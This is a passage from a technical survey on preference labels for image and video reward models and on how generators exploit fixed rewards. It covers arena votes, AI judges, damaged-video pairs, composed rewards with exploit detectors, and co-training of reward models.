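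The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training. After 10,000 votes, the reward model had received only about ten updates, which is very few for a network with 27 billion parameters. Training on the same 10,000 votes several times might have produced a much better model. Developers therefore probably need fewer votes than the table suggests.

The ranking of reward models also depends on the AI judge. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the generator trained with the full Arena reward model had a higher win rate than the one trained with PickScore (0.642 versus 0.581). With GPT-5.4, the PickScore generator did better (0.611 versus 0.561), although PickScore is a much smaller network trained on roughly a tenth as many choices.

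The final generator earned a rating of 1,202 from human voters on the live Arena leaderboard, compared with 1,133 for the original FLUX.2. A lead of that size corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The checklist rewards account for some of the lead. The voters came from the same site as the training labels, so the result may not hold for people with different tastes.

### Who are the voters?

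Arena voters choose to take part, and few site operators know much about them. *compar:IA* (2026), a report on the French government's arena for text models, says that the arena's users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that they tend to write short prompts to test a model instead of prompts for something they need. Something similar seems to happen with images. When the FLUX.2 researchers trained a generator on 100,000 unfiltered Arena prompts instead of 10,000 carefully filtered ones, it did 3.6 points worse.

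A few enthusiasts can also supply a large share of the votes. *3D Arena* (2025), on a voting site for generated 3D objects, reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 people. Half of them cast eight votes or fewer, and 3.7% cast more than 50. The paper presents this as evidence of broad participation, but that 3.7% could account for anything from an eighth to nearly two-thirds of all votes.

Voters also respond to presentation. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) studies formatting, length and vocabulary in about 137,000 votes from the French arena. It describes an earlier attempt to adjust another arena's ranking for length and formatting. The adjustment changed the ranking but couldn't show whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality. Strong colour and contrast may affect votes on images in the same way. A reward model of taste should arguably learn to take them into account, but a model of accuracy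 should ignore them.

Some votes may be dishonest, since companies benefit when their models rank highly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists Chatbot Arena's defences, including bot detection and a limit on votes from each internet address, but cites work showing that coordinated voting can inflate a model's rank. False votes that reach a reward model's training data would teach it to favour one generator's style.

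Developers who want labels from people whose demographics are known usually have to pay for them. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the UK and US at £9 an hour, with quotas for age, ethnicity and politics. A sensible compromise would be to train the reward model on free votes and use a smaller paid sample to check whose taste it has learned.

### Clicks, likes and retries

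Advertisers already train image reward models on clicks. *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) pairs advertising images for the same product and labels the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of viewers who click) as better. Its reward model also predicts the click-through rates.

*Evolving Creatives with Clicks* (2026) puts edited advertisements online and builds preference pairs from the clicks they receive, without using a reward model. The project also extracted visual attributes from over 550,000 advertisements and found 28 that were related to click-through rates. The paper argues that the usual measures of image quality are only loosely related to clicks. Advertisers can now optimise for clicks directly, but this weak relationship makes clicks a poor substitute for judgments of quality.

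Clicks are plentiful, but each comparison needs a lot of them. Suppose viewers click on one image 2.0% of the time and on another 2.2% of the time. To make that difference twice its standard error, the advertiser must show each image about 41,000 times. A popular shop can do this, but most images that people generate are seen only by the person who generated them.

Users of a generator give other signals, such as downloading, liking or sharing an output. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) explains the difficulty with the example of copying a chatbot's answer. A copy requires the user to like the answer and also to act on it:

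P(copy) = P(user likes it) × P(user copies it, if they like it)

Users copy some kinds of answers more often than others, even when they don't like them more. Code, for instance, is more useful to copy than advice. Suppose 60% of users like answer A and 40% like answer B. If 5% of those who like A copy it and 10% of those who like B do, B gets more copies (4% of users against 3%) although fewer people like it. A reward model that treats every missing copy as dislike would learn these copying habits along with differences in quality.

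Image downloads have the same problem, since someone who wants a wallpaper will download a picture that someone else enjoys without downloading. Retries are ambiguous for a different reason: a user who retries may have disliked the first picture or liked it enough to want more. These signals seem most useful for comparing outputs that people use for the same purpose, as in the pairs of advertisements for one product.

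### How reliable are AI judges as labellers?

An AI judge can label pairs of outputs for the price of the computation, but it is less reliable when the two outputs are similar. In Huang and colleagues' tests on videos with sound, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with people fell from 80% on easy pairs to 60% on hard ones, each with a margin of error of 6 or 7 points.

The fall from 80% to 60% is worse than it sounds. If p is the chance that a label is right and the errors are random, the number of labels needed to detect a weak preference grows roughly as follows:

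labels needed ∝ 1 / (2p − 1)²

A developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels when they are 80% accurate as when they are perfect, and 25 times as many when they are 60% accurate. AI labels may still be cheaper in those quantities, since computation costs much less than people's time. The music scorer trained on Qwen3-Omni's labels agreed with people more often than Qwen3-Omni itself did, which suggests that averaging over many labels can work.

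Averaging does not remove the judge's consistent errors. If the judge always scores the more typical subject higher, or misses a particular kind of fault, the reward model will learn the same error, however many labels it is trained on.

One remedy is rejection sampling, which generates many candidates and keeps only those that pass a test. Huang and colleagues used it to choose the written explanations for VA-Judger's second training stage. They kept Gemini's explanation of a hard pair only if Gemini picked the same winner as the annotators and scored that clip higher on every quality the annotators had ticked. Of the 9,146 explanations, 49% passed.

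Checking the qualities as well as the winner matters because a guess between two clips picks the right winner half the time. If Gemini could tell the better clip in 20% of the hard pairs and guessed in the rest, it would be right 60% of the time, and two-thirds of its correct verdicts would be lucky. A lucky verdict often comes with the wrong reasons, so the third step removes many of them.

Rejection sampling saved people from writing thousands of detailed explanations, but they still had to label all 9,146 pairs. The filter also tends to keep pairs on which Gemini and people already agree, so the explanations provide little information about cases where they disagree. The later training with GRPO needs only the human choices and ticked qualities, so it can use the pairs that the filter dropped.

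### Damaging a video on purpose

Developers can label video pairs without annotators by making a good video worse, because they already know which version is better. Shifting a soundtrack to train a synchrony scorer relies on the same idea. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) extends it to several qualities of silent video. Each pair contains a clip from Wan2.2, an open video generator, and a version with one thing changed, and the original is always labelled as preferred.

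Li and colleagues set three conditions for such an edit: people must be able to see the damage, the damage should affect only the quality under test, and the result should still look like something a generator might produce. They used eight edits and built a benchmark with 1,000 pairs for each. For each edit, the table shows the percentage of pairs on which people, the best of nine reward models for that edit, and GPT-4.1 each preferred the original.

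| Edit | Quality tested | People | Best reward model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the clip into six segments and shuffle them | Motion | 100 | 60.8 | 58.9 |
| Hold 8–12 frames so that the motion stutters | Motion | 93 | 71.6 | 64.7 |
| Regenerate the motion between fixed frames | Motion | 100 | 84.7 | 57.5 |
| Change one detail in the prompt | Match to prompt | 98 | 78.9 | 71.4 |
| Use 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | Visual quality | 84 | 80.5 | 77.1 |
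| Continue the first frame with a weaker generator | Overall | 98 | 76.3 | 69.6 |
| Use a weaker generator | Overall | 98 | 89.6 | 85.5 |
| Use a much weaker generator | Overall | 100 | 81.6 | 76.0 |

The human figures come from 45 pairs per edit. The method needs no other human judgments, because once these confirm that the edit is visible, the remaining pairs are labeled automatically. Li and colleagues also had raters compare single frames from the two versions to check whether regenerating the motion had damaged them. The raters called 41 of 45 pairs equal, so the visible damage was almost entirely in the movement.

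Reward models did worst on the shuffled clips, which contain the same frames as the originals in a different order. VideoReward, the best of them, scored the original higher 60.8% of the time, and six of the nine models did so at most 50% of the time. Ties counted as errors, which explains some of the lowest scores. PickScore scores each frame separately, so it cannot detect a change in their order.

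Giving the models more frames helped them detect stuttering but generally not shuffling. On shuffled clips, VideoReward rose to 66.1%, while GPT-4.1 got worse by 6.6 points. So most of these models judge a video more like a set of pictures than a sequence of events. Training a generator against them does little to teach it the order of events, such as that a glass falls before it breaks.

Developers can also adjust the difficulty. With 16 denoising steps instead of 8, the damage is milder, and eight of the nine reward models were 7 to 14 points less accurate. This is useful because faults become subtler as generators improve, and developers can apply the same edits to a new generator's clips.

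### Recognising the generator instead of judging the video

Existing benchmarks had not revealed the problem with frame order. Li and colleagues ranked nine reward models on shuffled clips and found no reliable relationship with the models' rankings on five published benchmarks. One reason is that many benchmark pairs come from generators of very different quality, so a reward model can succeed by recognising which generator made each clip.

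To measure this, they built a predictor that receives only the names of the two generators, not their videos, and chooses the generator that won more often in a separate part of the data. The predictor matched people's choices on 77.4% of pairs in Liu and colleagues' video benchmark, 74.1% in GenAI-Bench and 78.2% in VBench-2.0. VideoReward matched 73.2% in Liu and colleagues' benchmark and 69.9% in GenAI-Bench. A few newer scorers beat the predictor, but the best result on Liu and colleagues' benchmark was 77.5%, only 0.1 points higher.

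These human labels can still be correct, because people did prefer the better generator's clips. But a reward model that learns to recognise the generator is no help in GRPO or best-of-N, which compare clips from the same generator. Collecting more votes between different generators, as arenas do, will not fix this. Five of Li and colleagues' eight edits avoid the problem because the same generator makes both clips.

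### Does training on damaged videos work?

Li and colleagues trained a reward model, IsoVRM, on 160,000 damaged pairs, 20,000 for each edit. One version started from Qwen2-VL-2B, the general model that VideoReward also started from, and used no human preference labels. A second version started from VideoReward itself, so it combined human labels with damaged pairs. The table gives each version's percentage agreement with human labels.

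| Benchmark | VideoReward (human labels) | IsoVRM (damaged pairs) | IsoVRM (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBench-2.0 | 56.3 | 60.1 | 63.5 |
| Liu and colleagues' benchmark | 73.2 | 71.5 | 73.3 |
| GenAI-Bench | 69.9 | 67.9 | 68.2 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 66.4 | 61.2 | 69.0 |

IsoVRM, which uses no human preference labels, beat VideoReward by 3.8 points on VBench-2.0 but trailed it on the other three benchmarks. One of those three has only 116 pairs, so the gap there is about six pairs. VBench-2.0 includes two generators that were not in VideoReward's training data, Sora and HunyuanVideo, and VideoReward underrated both. People preferred Sora in 62% of its comparisons, but VideoReward scored it higher in only 48%. VideoReward may have partly learned to favor certain generators, though with only four generators the pattern could be chance.

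On every benchmark, the combined version did at least as well as the version trained only on damaged pairs, so the two sources seem to contain different information.

On new clips with the same eight edits, both versions of IsoVRM chose the original at least 99% of the time for six edits and 85–90% of the time for shuffled frames. One of the six was the reduction in denoising steps, where people had preferred the original only 84% of the time. The scorers may therefore have learned to detect traces of the edit that viewers can't see or don't mind. Li and colleagues did not test whether the scorers stay accurate on new kinds of edit.

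They then used each reward model to train a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 with GRPO, and named the resulting generators IsoWan. People compared the generators' videos on 80 prompts. The generator trained with the label-free IsoVRM won 55.4% of its comparisons, the one trained with the combined version 51.2%, and the one trained with VideoReward 43.3%. Agreement among the ratings was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.18), and with so few prompts the order of the first two is uncertain. But both did better than VideoReward's generator, which is encouraging for a method that needs so few human judgments.

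The automatic results are less convincing. The average score on VBench-2.0 rose from 47.3 for the original generator to 49.0 with VideoReward, 49.8 with the label-free IsoVRM and 51.5 with the combined version. Much of the combined version's 2.5-point lead over VideoReward came from a single category, consistency between camera angles, where it scored 70 and VideoReward's generator scored 33. Without that category, the lead shrinks to about 0.6 points. Without the diversity category as well, the combined version falls slightly behind.

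The generator did not improve on frame order, the weakness that the method exposed. On the test of whether movements happen in the right order, the score fell from 19.9 for the original generator to 17.7 and 13.8 for the two IsoWan versions. Scores for mechanics also fell, by 9 to 12 points, while those for human anatomy improved. One possible reason frame order did not improve is that real generators seldom shuffle whole segments. If all eight clips in a GRPO group play in a sensible order, a scorer that detects shuffling cannot distinguish between them.

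Pairs made by damaging a sample also cannot train a reward model to judge aesthetics, because a program can make a video stutter but has no set procedure for making a composition slightly less beautiful.

### Real recordings as the preferred side

A developer can also pair a real recording with a generated one and label the real one as better. This is most useful when all the generated options are bad. If a generator draws three handshakes and the fingers merge in every one, a vote between them provides little information about what a handshake should look like.

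Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RealDPO*, used this method to improve human movement in video. They collected about 5,000 clips of everyday actions, such as eating, walking and sports, from the stock site Pexels. An AI model removed poor clips, people checked the rest, and another AI model wrote captions. CogVideoX-5B, an open generator, then made three videos from each caption, and DPO trained it to prefer the real clip to those three. The method needs no reward model, and people check each real clip once instead of judging pairs.

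In a user study, people ranked the results of five methods, and the researchers converted the ranks into scores out of 100. RealDPO scored 73.3 for overall quality, and the original generator scored 65.6. Ordinary training on the real clips alone scored 58.2, so RealDPO's improvement seems to come from contrasting those clips with the generator's mistakes. DPO on generated videos labelled by a reward model scored 61.0.

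Automatic measures showed almost no difference. When Qwen2-VL judged the motion, RealDPO passed 91.7% of the checks, the original generator passed 90.2%, and two of the other methods passed 92.0%. AI judges are often weak on motion, so the user study is probably better evidence.

The main risk is that the generator learns to imitate whatever separates real recordings from generated ones, whether or not it improves the video. Real clips have sensor noise, camera shake and compression marks. If the real clip is always labeled as the better one, DPO rewards these features as much as natural movement. Cheng and colleagues' test covered everyday human actions, where looking real and looking good are nearly the same thing. A good video of a cartoon or a dragon doesn't have to look real, and there may be no recording to use.

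Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, reduced this risk for images by making both images in each pair from the same photograph. A program finds the part of the picture that draws the eye, and an old generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, repaints it. The repainted part usually looks worse, so the original is labeled as the preferred image. The rest of the picture is nearly identical in both versions, so the generator being trained learns little from it about camera noise in general.

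With 512 such pairs, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's average HPSv3 score rose from 10.0 to 12.8. Diffusion-DPO with 851,000 human-labelled pairs raised it only to 10.8. The gap was much smaller on PickScore (22.8 against 22.7). HPSv3 may be biased towards the photographs, because they came from HPDv3, the dataset that also supplied its training data. The method also depends indirectly on human labels, because the researchers used PickScore to choose the 512 pairs. Still, 18 people who compared images for 60 prompts preferred the generator trained on those pairs to the alternatives.

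DPO on these pairs did little by itself, because real photographs are too different from what the generator normally produces. Chen and colleagues first had to train the generator to make images that were harder to distinguish from the photographs. (Some methods that train the reward model alongside the generator use real examples in a similar way.) Using more than 512 pairs brought little further improvement, even though photographs are plentiful.

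The same study has the clearest evidence that realness is different from quality. When Chen and colleagues replaced the photographs with popular AI-generated images from Civitai, an image-sharing site, an older generator scored 8.7 instead of 7.3 on HPSv3 and improved on the other five automatic measures. Some of those measures were trained on preferences similar to those that make an image popular, which gives Civitai an advantage. Still, popularity, another label that users provide for free, was evidently a better guide to which images people prefer than whether an image was a photograph.

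### Comparing the sources

Developers can choose a source based on the quality they want to improve. Votes work for appearance, while damaged copies work for stutter, missing details and timing. Real recordings are most useful for movements the generator cannot yet produce well.

| Source | What produces the label | Main cost | Suitable qualities | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks inside a product | A user enlarges one of four images | Running a popular product | Appearance, match to the user's intention | Personal projects and habits |
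| Arena votes | A visitor compares two unnamed outputs | Two free outputs per vote | Overall appeal | Self-selected voters, differences between generators |
| Clicks and downloads | A user acts on an output | Thousands of showings per comparison | Usefulness for one purpose | Reasons for acting other than quality |
| AI judges | A general model compares outputs | Computation | Visible or audible differences that are fairly clear | Consistent blind spots, errors on close pairs |
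| Damaged copies | A program makes one side worse | Computation and one small human check per edit | Motion, timing, match to prompt, technical quality | Traces of the edit, faults that generators rarely make |
| Real recordings | The real side wins automatically | Finding and checking good recordings | Natural movement, anatomy, fine detail | Realness in place of quality |

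## How do generators exploit fixed rewards, and do combined rewards prevent it?

A fixed reward does not change during training, so its errors remain while the generator gets better at raising the score. Eventually, exploiting those errors raises the score faster than improving the output does. Combining several rewards makes this harder and can give much better results, but generators still learn to produce faults that none of the rewards penalises.

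### Why can more training lower quality?

Suppose a score is the sum of an output's true quality and a random error. A high score then reflects some real quality and some luck. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed, the real share of a score's lead over the average is:

real share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the variance of the error is a third of the variance of the quality, an output that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 3 points above average in quality.

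Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that this kind of error cannot explain a fall in quality, because it shrinks the gains but a higher score still means a better output. Quality can fall only if the errors get worse as the score rises. This is plausible because a reward model learns from ordinary outputs, while training pushes the generator towards unusual ones, for which the scores may be little better than guesses.

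Gao and colleagues measured the fall in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from most of these labels. The researchers then optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, which served as the true quality. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the results fitted two formulas:

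best-of-N: true gain = d(α − β·d)
reinforcement learning: true gain = d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted results accurately up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels both improved results.

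Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given number of labels can take a model. In their simplified setting, the gain can't exceed:

σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the limit stops rising once K reaches 7.6. With ten times as many comparisons, it stops rising at 9.9, and the largest possible gain is only 14% higher. A formula of this form closely fitted their experiments, which also used text and a large reward model in place of people.

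Image generators show a similar pattern. When the FLUX.2 researchers trained the generator on the Arena reward model alone, the score from that model kept rising. But the generator never won more than 50.7% of comparisons with its original version, and it followed prompts less and less well.

### What do the exploits look like?

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, against different rewards. With the preference scorer HPSv2, the colours became so saturated that the images looked unreal, and the objects matched the prompt less well. With an object detector as the reward, the generator drew simple scenes built around the requested objects, and the images became less varied. An AI judge that checked how well the images matched the prompt had much the same effect.

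*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that training a generator only to produce legible text, as scored by text recognition, led to noisy images with blurry backgrounds.

Other exploits add things the prompt didn't request. Kao and colleagues asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. After 500 training steps with HPSv3, the generator added a person, and the image still got a high score. The FLUX.2 researchers found garbled writing on a napkin when the prompt asked for no text. They also found a drift towards photorealism, which replaced the storybook style one prompt requested. Both faults appeared even though their reward already combined preference, faithfulness and a check for unrequested additions.

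Hong and colleagues found malformed objects with every reward they tried, including a combination of HPSv2 and the object detector. The generators drew duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. HPSv2, the detector and the LAION aesthetic predictor can't discourage these faults because they mostly fail to detect them. The researchers tested this on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one malformed image. HPSv2 gave the clean image the higher score in 53% of pairs, and the LAION predictor did so in only 42%. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

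Loss of variety is harder to notice because each image may still look good. When Liu and colleagues trained with PickScore and no KL penalty, the images kept their quality but became much more alike. PickScore scores each image separately, so ten near-copies of a high-scoring image can score as well as ten different images.

### Why do videos stop moving?

Video generators often raise their scores by producing less movement. *GraftOOD* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) trained Wan2.1-1.3B on HPSv3, which scores each frame separately. The average score rose from 4.70 to 8.10, while Dynamic Degree, VBench's measure of how much videos move, fell from 48.6 to 4.9. VisionReward, which was not used in training, also gave the new videos higher scores, so checking the results with it would not have revealed the loss of movement.

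VideoReward fails in a similar way to HPSv3, even though it has a separate motion score and HPSv3 can't measure movement. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, training on VideoReward alone cut Dynamic Degree, which measures movement, from 54.2 to 2.8.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested VideoReward's motion score in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*. They made three copies of each edited video, two with repeated frames and one completely frozen. The motion score ranked a copy first in 98% of cases. Random scores would do so 75% of the time, since three of the four candidates are copies. The motion score seems to reward videos for lacking motion faults. VideoReward's overall score ranked a copy first in 76% of cases, about the same as chance. In a separate study, 25 raters preferred the original to the least altered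 copy in 96% of votes.

Such a bias doesn't always reduce movement. Li, Gao and colleagues also tested a reward that combined how well a video followed the instruction, how well it preserved the source video and how similar its frames were to each other. Training with this reward reduced movement by 61% in one generator but increased it by 19% in another.

The obvious remedy is to reward movement. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* added a reward based on optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between frames. Combined with HPSv3 and parts of VideoReward, this reward raised Dynamic Degree to 75.0 and the overall VBench score from 76.0 to 84.1. Fu and colleagues tried a similar addition to HPSv3, but it only reduced the decline. VBench also uses optical flow to measure movement, so the Dynamic Degree score partly reflects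 what the generator was trained to maximise. A shaky camera can also raise that score.

Li, Gao and colleagues instead trained a new scorer that receives the differences between successive frames as well as the video. Its training pairs contrast real edits with stiller copies and with fake movement, made by distorting each frame at random, so it should penalise both stillness and jitter. The scorer never ranked a stiller copy first on their main test, and the two generators trained against it moved 1% and 9% more than before.

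### What do the usual restraints cost?

The most common restraint is a KL penalty for moving away from the original generator. He and colleagues explain its effect by comparing two images, x and y, under the best solution to the penalised goal:

P(x)/P(y) = P₀(x)/P₀(y) × exp((r(x) − r(y))/β)

P₀ is the original generator's probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose an exploit was originally 1,000 times rarer than a normal image but scores 3 points higher. With β = 1, the exploit is still about 50 times rarer than the normal image, but with β = 0.3 it becomes about 22 times more common than the normal image.

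The same formula shows that the penalty holds back a good image that the original generator almost never made just as much as an exploit. Liu and colleagues reached the same reward with a penalty as without one, and the penalty preserved image quality, but training took longer. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a moderate penalty reduced early exploitation without lowering any of the final rewards.

He and colleagues reduce the penalty's drawbacks by penalising only about 10% of the images, those whose high scores look suspicious. They compare the share of the batch that an image beats on the training reward with the average share it beats on two other scorers, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. If an image beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% and 40% on the others, the gap is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60, and the penalty probably applies. A fault that the other scorers also miss can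 escape the penalty. The method also updates the reference generator from time to time, so that the penalty doesn't keep pulling towards an outdated model.

Early stopping is simpler. Developers save copies of the generator during training and keep one from before the quality falls. They need an independent measure of quality to tell when the fall begins, and they give up any improvement that further training would have brought. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) also argues that stopping early leaves the causes of the exploits in place.

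Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty was no better than early stopping, because true quality depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty and early stopping were not equivalent for images. The studies may disagree because of their methods or their settings, and Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be sensitive to the settings.

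Best-of-N limits exploitation because it can only choose among the generator's ordinary outputs. Li, Gao and colleagues saw no comparable loss of movement when they used it, but it requires more compute for every request.

Combining scorers helps when they make different mistakes. Hong and colleagues got more balanced results from HPSv2 and the detector together than from either alone, but the colours were still too strong. They then built a detector for malformed images, using about 200 examples to optimise an AI judge's instructions. Adding it to HPSv2 raised the realism of Janus-Pro's images on WISE from 0.45 to 0.58, as judged by GPT-4o, but lowered their aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Some of that loss is probably welcome, since the old score seems to have rewarded excessive colour.

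Larger scorers cost more to run, and generators can exploit them too. ByteDance's experiments with RewardDance showed that larger scorers can train better generators, but the 27-billion-parameter Arena reward model barely improved FLUX.2 when used alone.

### The Arena recipe

In October 2026, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* combined four kinds of signal:

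1. A preference reward, either the Arena reward model or PickScore, covers general appeal.
2. A faithfulness reward is the share of checklist questions about the prompt that an AI judge answers with yes.
3. A constraint reward uses similar questions to check for unwanted additions, such as "Is the background completely plain?" It applies only when the prompt calls for strict adherence.
4. Two detectors look for known exploits. One checks for garbled or needlessly repeated text. The other compares the image with one from the original generator and checks whether it has become more photorealistic, but only if the prompt asks for a different style.

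A language model labels prompts in advance as strict or not. A prompt for a spaceship "with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is not, because it leaves room for invention. The model labeled about 31% of the 10,000 training prompts strict. In a check of 400 other prompts, people agreed with its labels 89.5% of the time.

The rewards have different scales, so the recipe first normalises each one over the current batch of images:

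z = (r − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A detected exploit then cancels the preference reward if it is positive:

adjusted z(preference) = z(preference) − v · max(z(preference), 0)

Here v is 1 if an applicable detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. The total reward is:

R = adjusted z(preference) + z(faithfulness) + g · z(constraint)

The value of g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others. DiffusionNFT then trains the generator on the totals.

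Suppose the prompt is "a watercolour of a lighthouse, with nothing else in the picture". One image looks like a photograph, and the other is a real watercolour.

| | Photographic image | Watercolour |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Exploit detected (v) | 1 | 0 |
| Adjusted preference | 2.0 − 2.0 = 0 | 0.4 |
| Faithfulness | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Constraint | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total without the detector | 2.4 | 1.2 |
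| Total with the detector | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The detector makes training favour the watercolour instead of the photographic image. If the photographic image had a preference score of −0.5, the veto would leave that score unchanged, so an exploit never improves a bad score.

### How much does each part help?

AI judges compared the original FLUX.2-dev with versions trained using different parts of the recipe, on 1,000 prompts. The table shows the trained versions' win rates, where 0.5 means no improvement. Each has a margin of error of about 0.025.

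| Rewards used | Arena model, judged by Gemini | PickScore, judged by Gemini | Arena model, judged by GPT-5.4 | PickScore, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.461 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.537 |
| Those two and constraint | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.611 |
| All three, detectors as vetoes | 0.635 | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
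| All three, detectors as an added reward | 0.526 | 0.419 | 0.473 | 0.411 |
| Average of two trained models | 0.660 | 0.626 | 0.572 | 0.623 |

The strongest result is that combining the preference and faithfulness rewards reliably improved the generator with both preference models and both judges, while neither reward did so alone. With the combined reward, a generator that omits requested objects to make a prettier picture gets a lower faithfulness score, and it can't make up for a dull picture just by including every object, because the preference score drops.

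The generator could exploit that combination too, because adding extra objects can make the requested ones easier to recognise. For example, one prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the generator also put a solid toy horse on the table. The constraint reward addresses this, but its benefit is less certain. Gemini's win rate rose by 5 points with the Arena model and hardly at all with PickScore, while GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern. Applying the constraint to every prompt removed harmless background detail, in one case leaving a flat white field, and lowered Gemini's win rate from 0.642 to 0.605 with the Arena model.

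With the Arena model and Gemini as the judge, the win rate was 0.635 when the detectors acted as vetoes and 0.526 when passing them earned a reward. A generator can earn the added reward by avoiding writing or photographic detail, even if the image gets no better. Normalisation may make this worse. If 95% of images pass a detector, a passing image gets about +0.2 and a failing one about −4.4. That penalty can outweigh the rest of the reward, even when the detector is wrong.

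The vetoes did not raise the overall win rate, which was 0.642 without them. With the vetoes, clean text accounted for 9% of the generator's wins, up from 3%, and faithfulness for 16%, up from 9%. The detectors therefore probably worked as intended but made the generator worse in other respects.

The final generator is an equal average of the weight changes from two training runs, one with detectors and one without. It scored higher than either run, and higher than an average of two copies from the same run (0.660 against 0.644). The researchers attribute the gain to the different rewards. Averaging two separate runs with the same rewards might have given a similar gain, but the researchers did not test this.

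### Does the recipe work for people?

FLUX.2-dev gained 69 Elo points on the live Arena leaderboard. The version without detectors or averaging gained 57, and the 12-point difference is within the margin of error. Ideogram 4, which started from a higher rating, gained about 20 points with the first three rewards and one for correct text. With the Arena model as the preference reward, AI judges again ranked preference alone below preference with faithfulness, and they ranked the version with the constraint reward first.

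The live votes are good evidence that the whole recipe improves these two generators. The evidence for its individual parts is weaker because it comes from AI judges and a single run of each version, so luck in training could explain some of the smaller differences.

They also saved five copies of the model from each run and reported the one that did best on the same 1,000 prompts, which probably inflates every win rate by a point or two. On 791 prompts from the MMRB2 benchmark, which were not used to choose the copies, the average of the two models still did best, at 0.601. But the constraint reward's advantage over preference and faithfulness alone shrank to 0.7 points (0.563 against 0.556).

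Most of the researchers work for Arena, which also runs the leaderboard. Blind voting makes favouritism difficult, but a test on an unrelated site would be more convincing.

A more basic limitation of the detectors is that developers can write one only after they have seen the exploit. The FLUX.2 researchers trained a generator, examined 205 of its failures, wrote the two detectors, and then trained a second generator. A third exploit would have gone unpenalised until someone noticed it and repeated the process. Alternatively, developers can update the reward model on the generator's latest outputs during training, so that it can learn to recognise new exploits as they appear.

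## Why and how is a reward model trained alongside the generator?

Co-training updates the reward model on the generator's latest outputs during post-training, so that its scores stay meaningful as the generator changes. Most co-training methods use no new human labels, because a generator can change a great deal within an hour or two of training, faster than people can readily label its outputs. Instead, they start from a set of good reference images or clips and train the reward model to score these above whatever the generator currently makes. Updating the reward model can slow reward hacking, but it can also train the generator to imitate the references, and without other restraints it has not prevented collapse.

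### Why aren't more labels on the old outputs enough?

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that even unlimited labels on the original outputs would not solve the problem. They compare two reward models of the same design. R₀ fits people's preferences between the original generator's outputs as well as possible. Rₜ does the same for the outputs that the generator produces after t training steps. On those later outputs:

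loss(R₀) ≥ loss(Rₜ)

This is true by definition, and the two losses are typically equal only before training starts. They differ because no reward model captures human preferences perfectly, so a model's accuracy depends on the outputs it learned from.

A simple example shows how this can mislead a generator. Suppose people's ratings of an image depend only on its colour saturation s, on a scale from 0 to 10:

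rating = s × (10 − s)

In a simple example, people rate images highest at a saturation of 5. The original generator makes images spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the reward model can only fit a straight line to their ratings. The best fit rises by 6 points per unit of saturation, so training pushes the generator to 10, where people's rating is 0. A million more ratings of the original images would produce the same line.

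If people keep rating the newest images and the line is refitted to their ratings, it gets flatter as the images approach a saturation of 5. Once the images are spread evenly around 5, the line is level and the generator stops changing. But the line has to be refitted often. If it isn't refitted until the images lie between 6 and 10, the new line falls by 6 points per unit of saturation and sends the generator back past 5 towards the other extreme.

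### How quickly does a fixed reward fail?

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained the video generator Wan2.1-1.3B against a fixed reward model that scores latents. The table shows the reward and three VBench scores. Motion is VBench's Dynamic Degree.

| Training step | Reward | Motion | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 |
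| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 |

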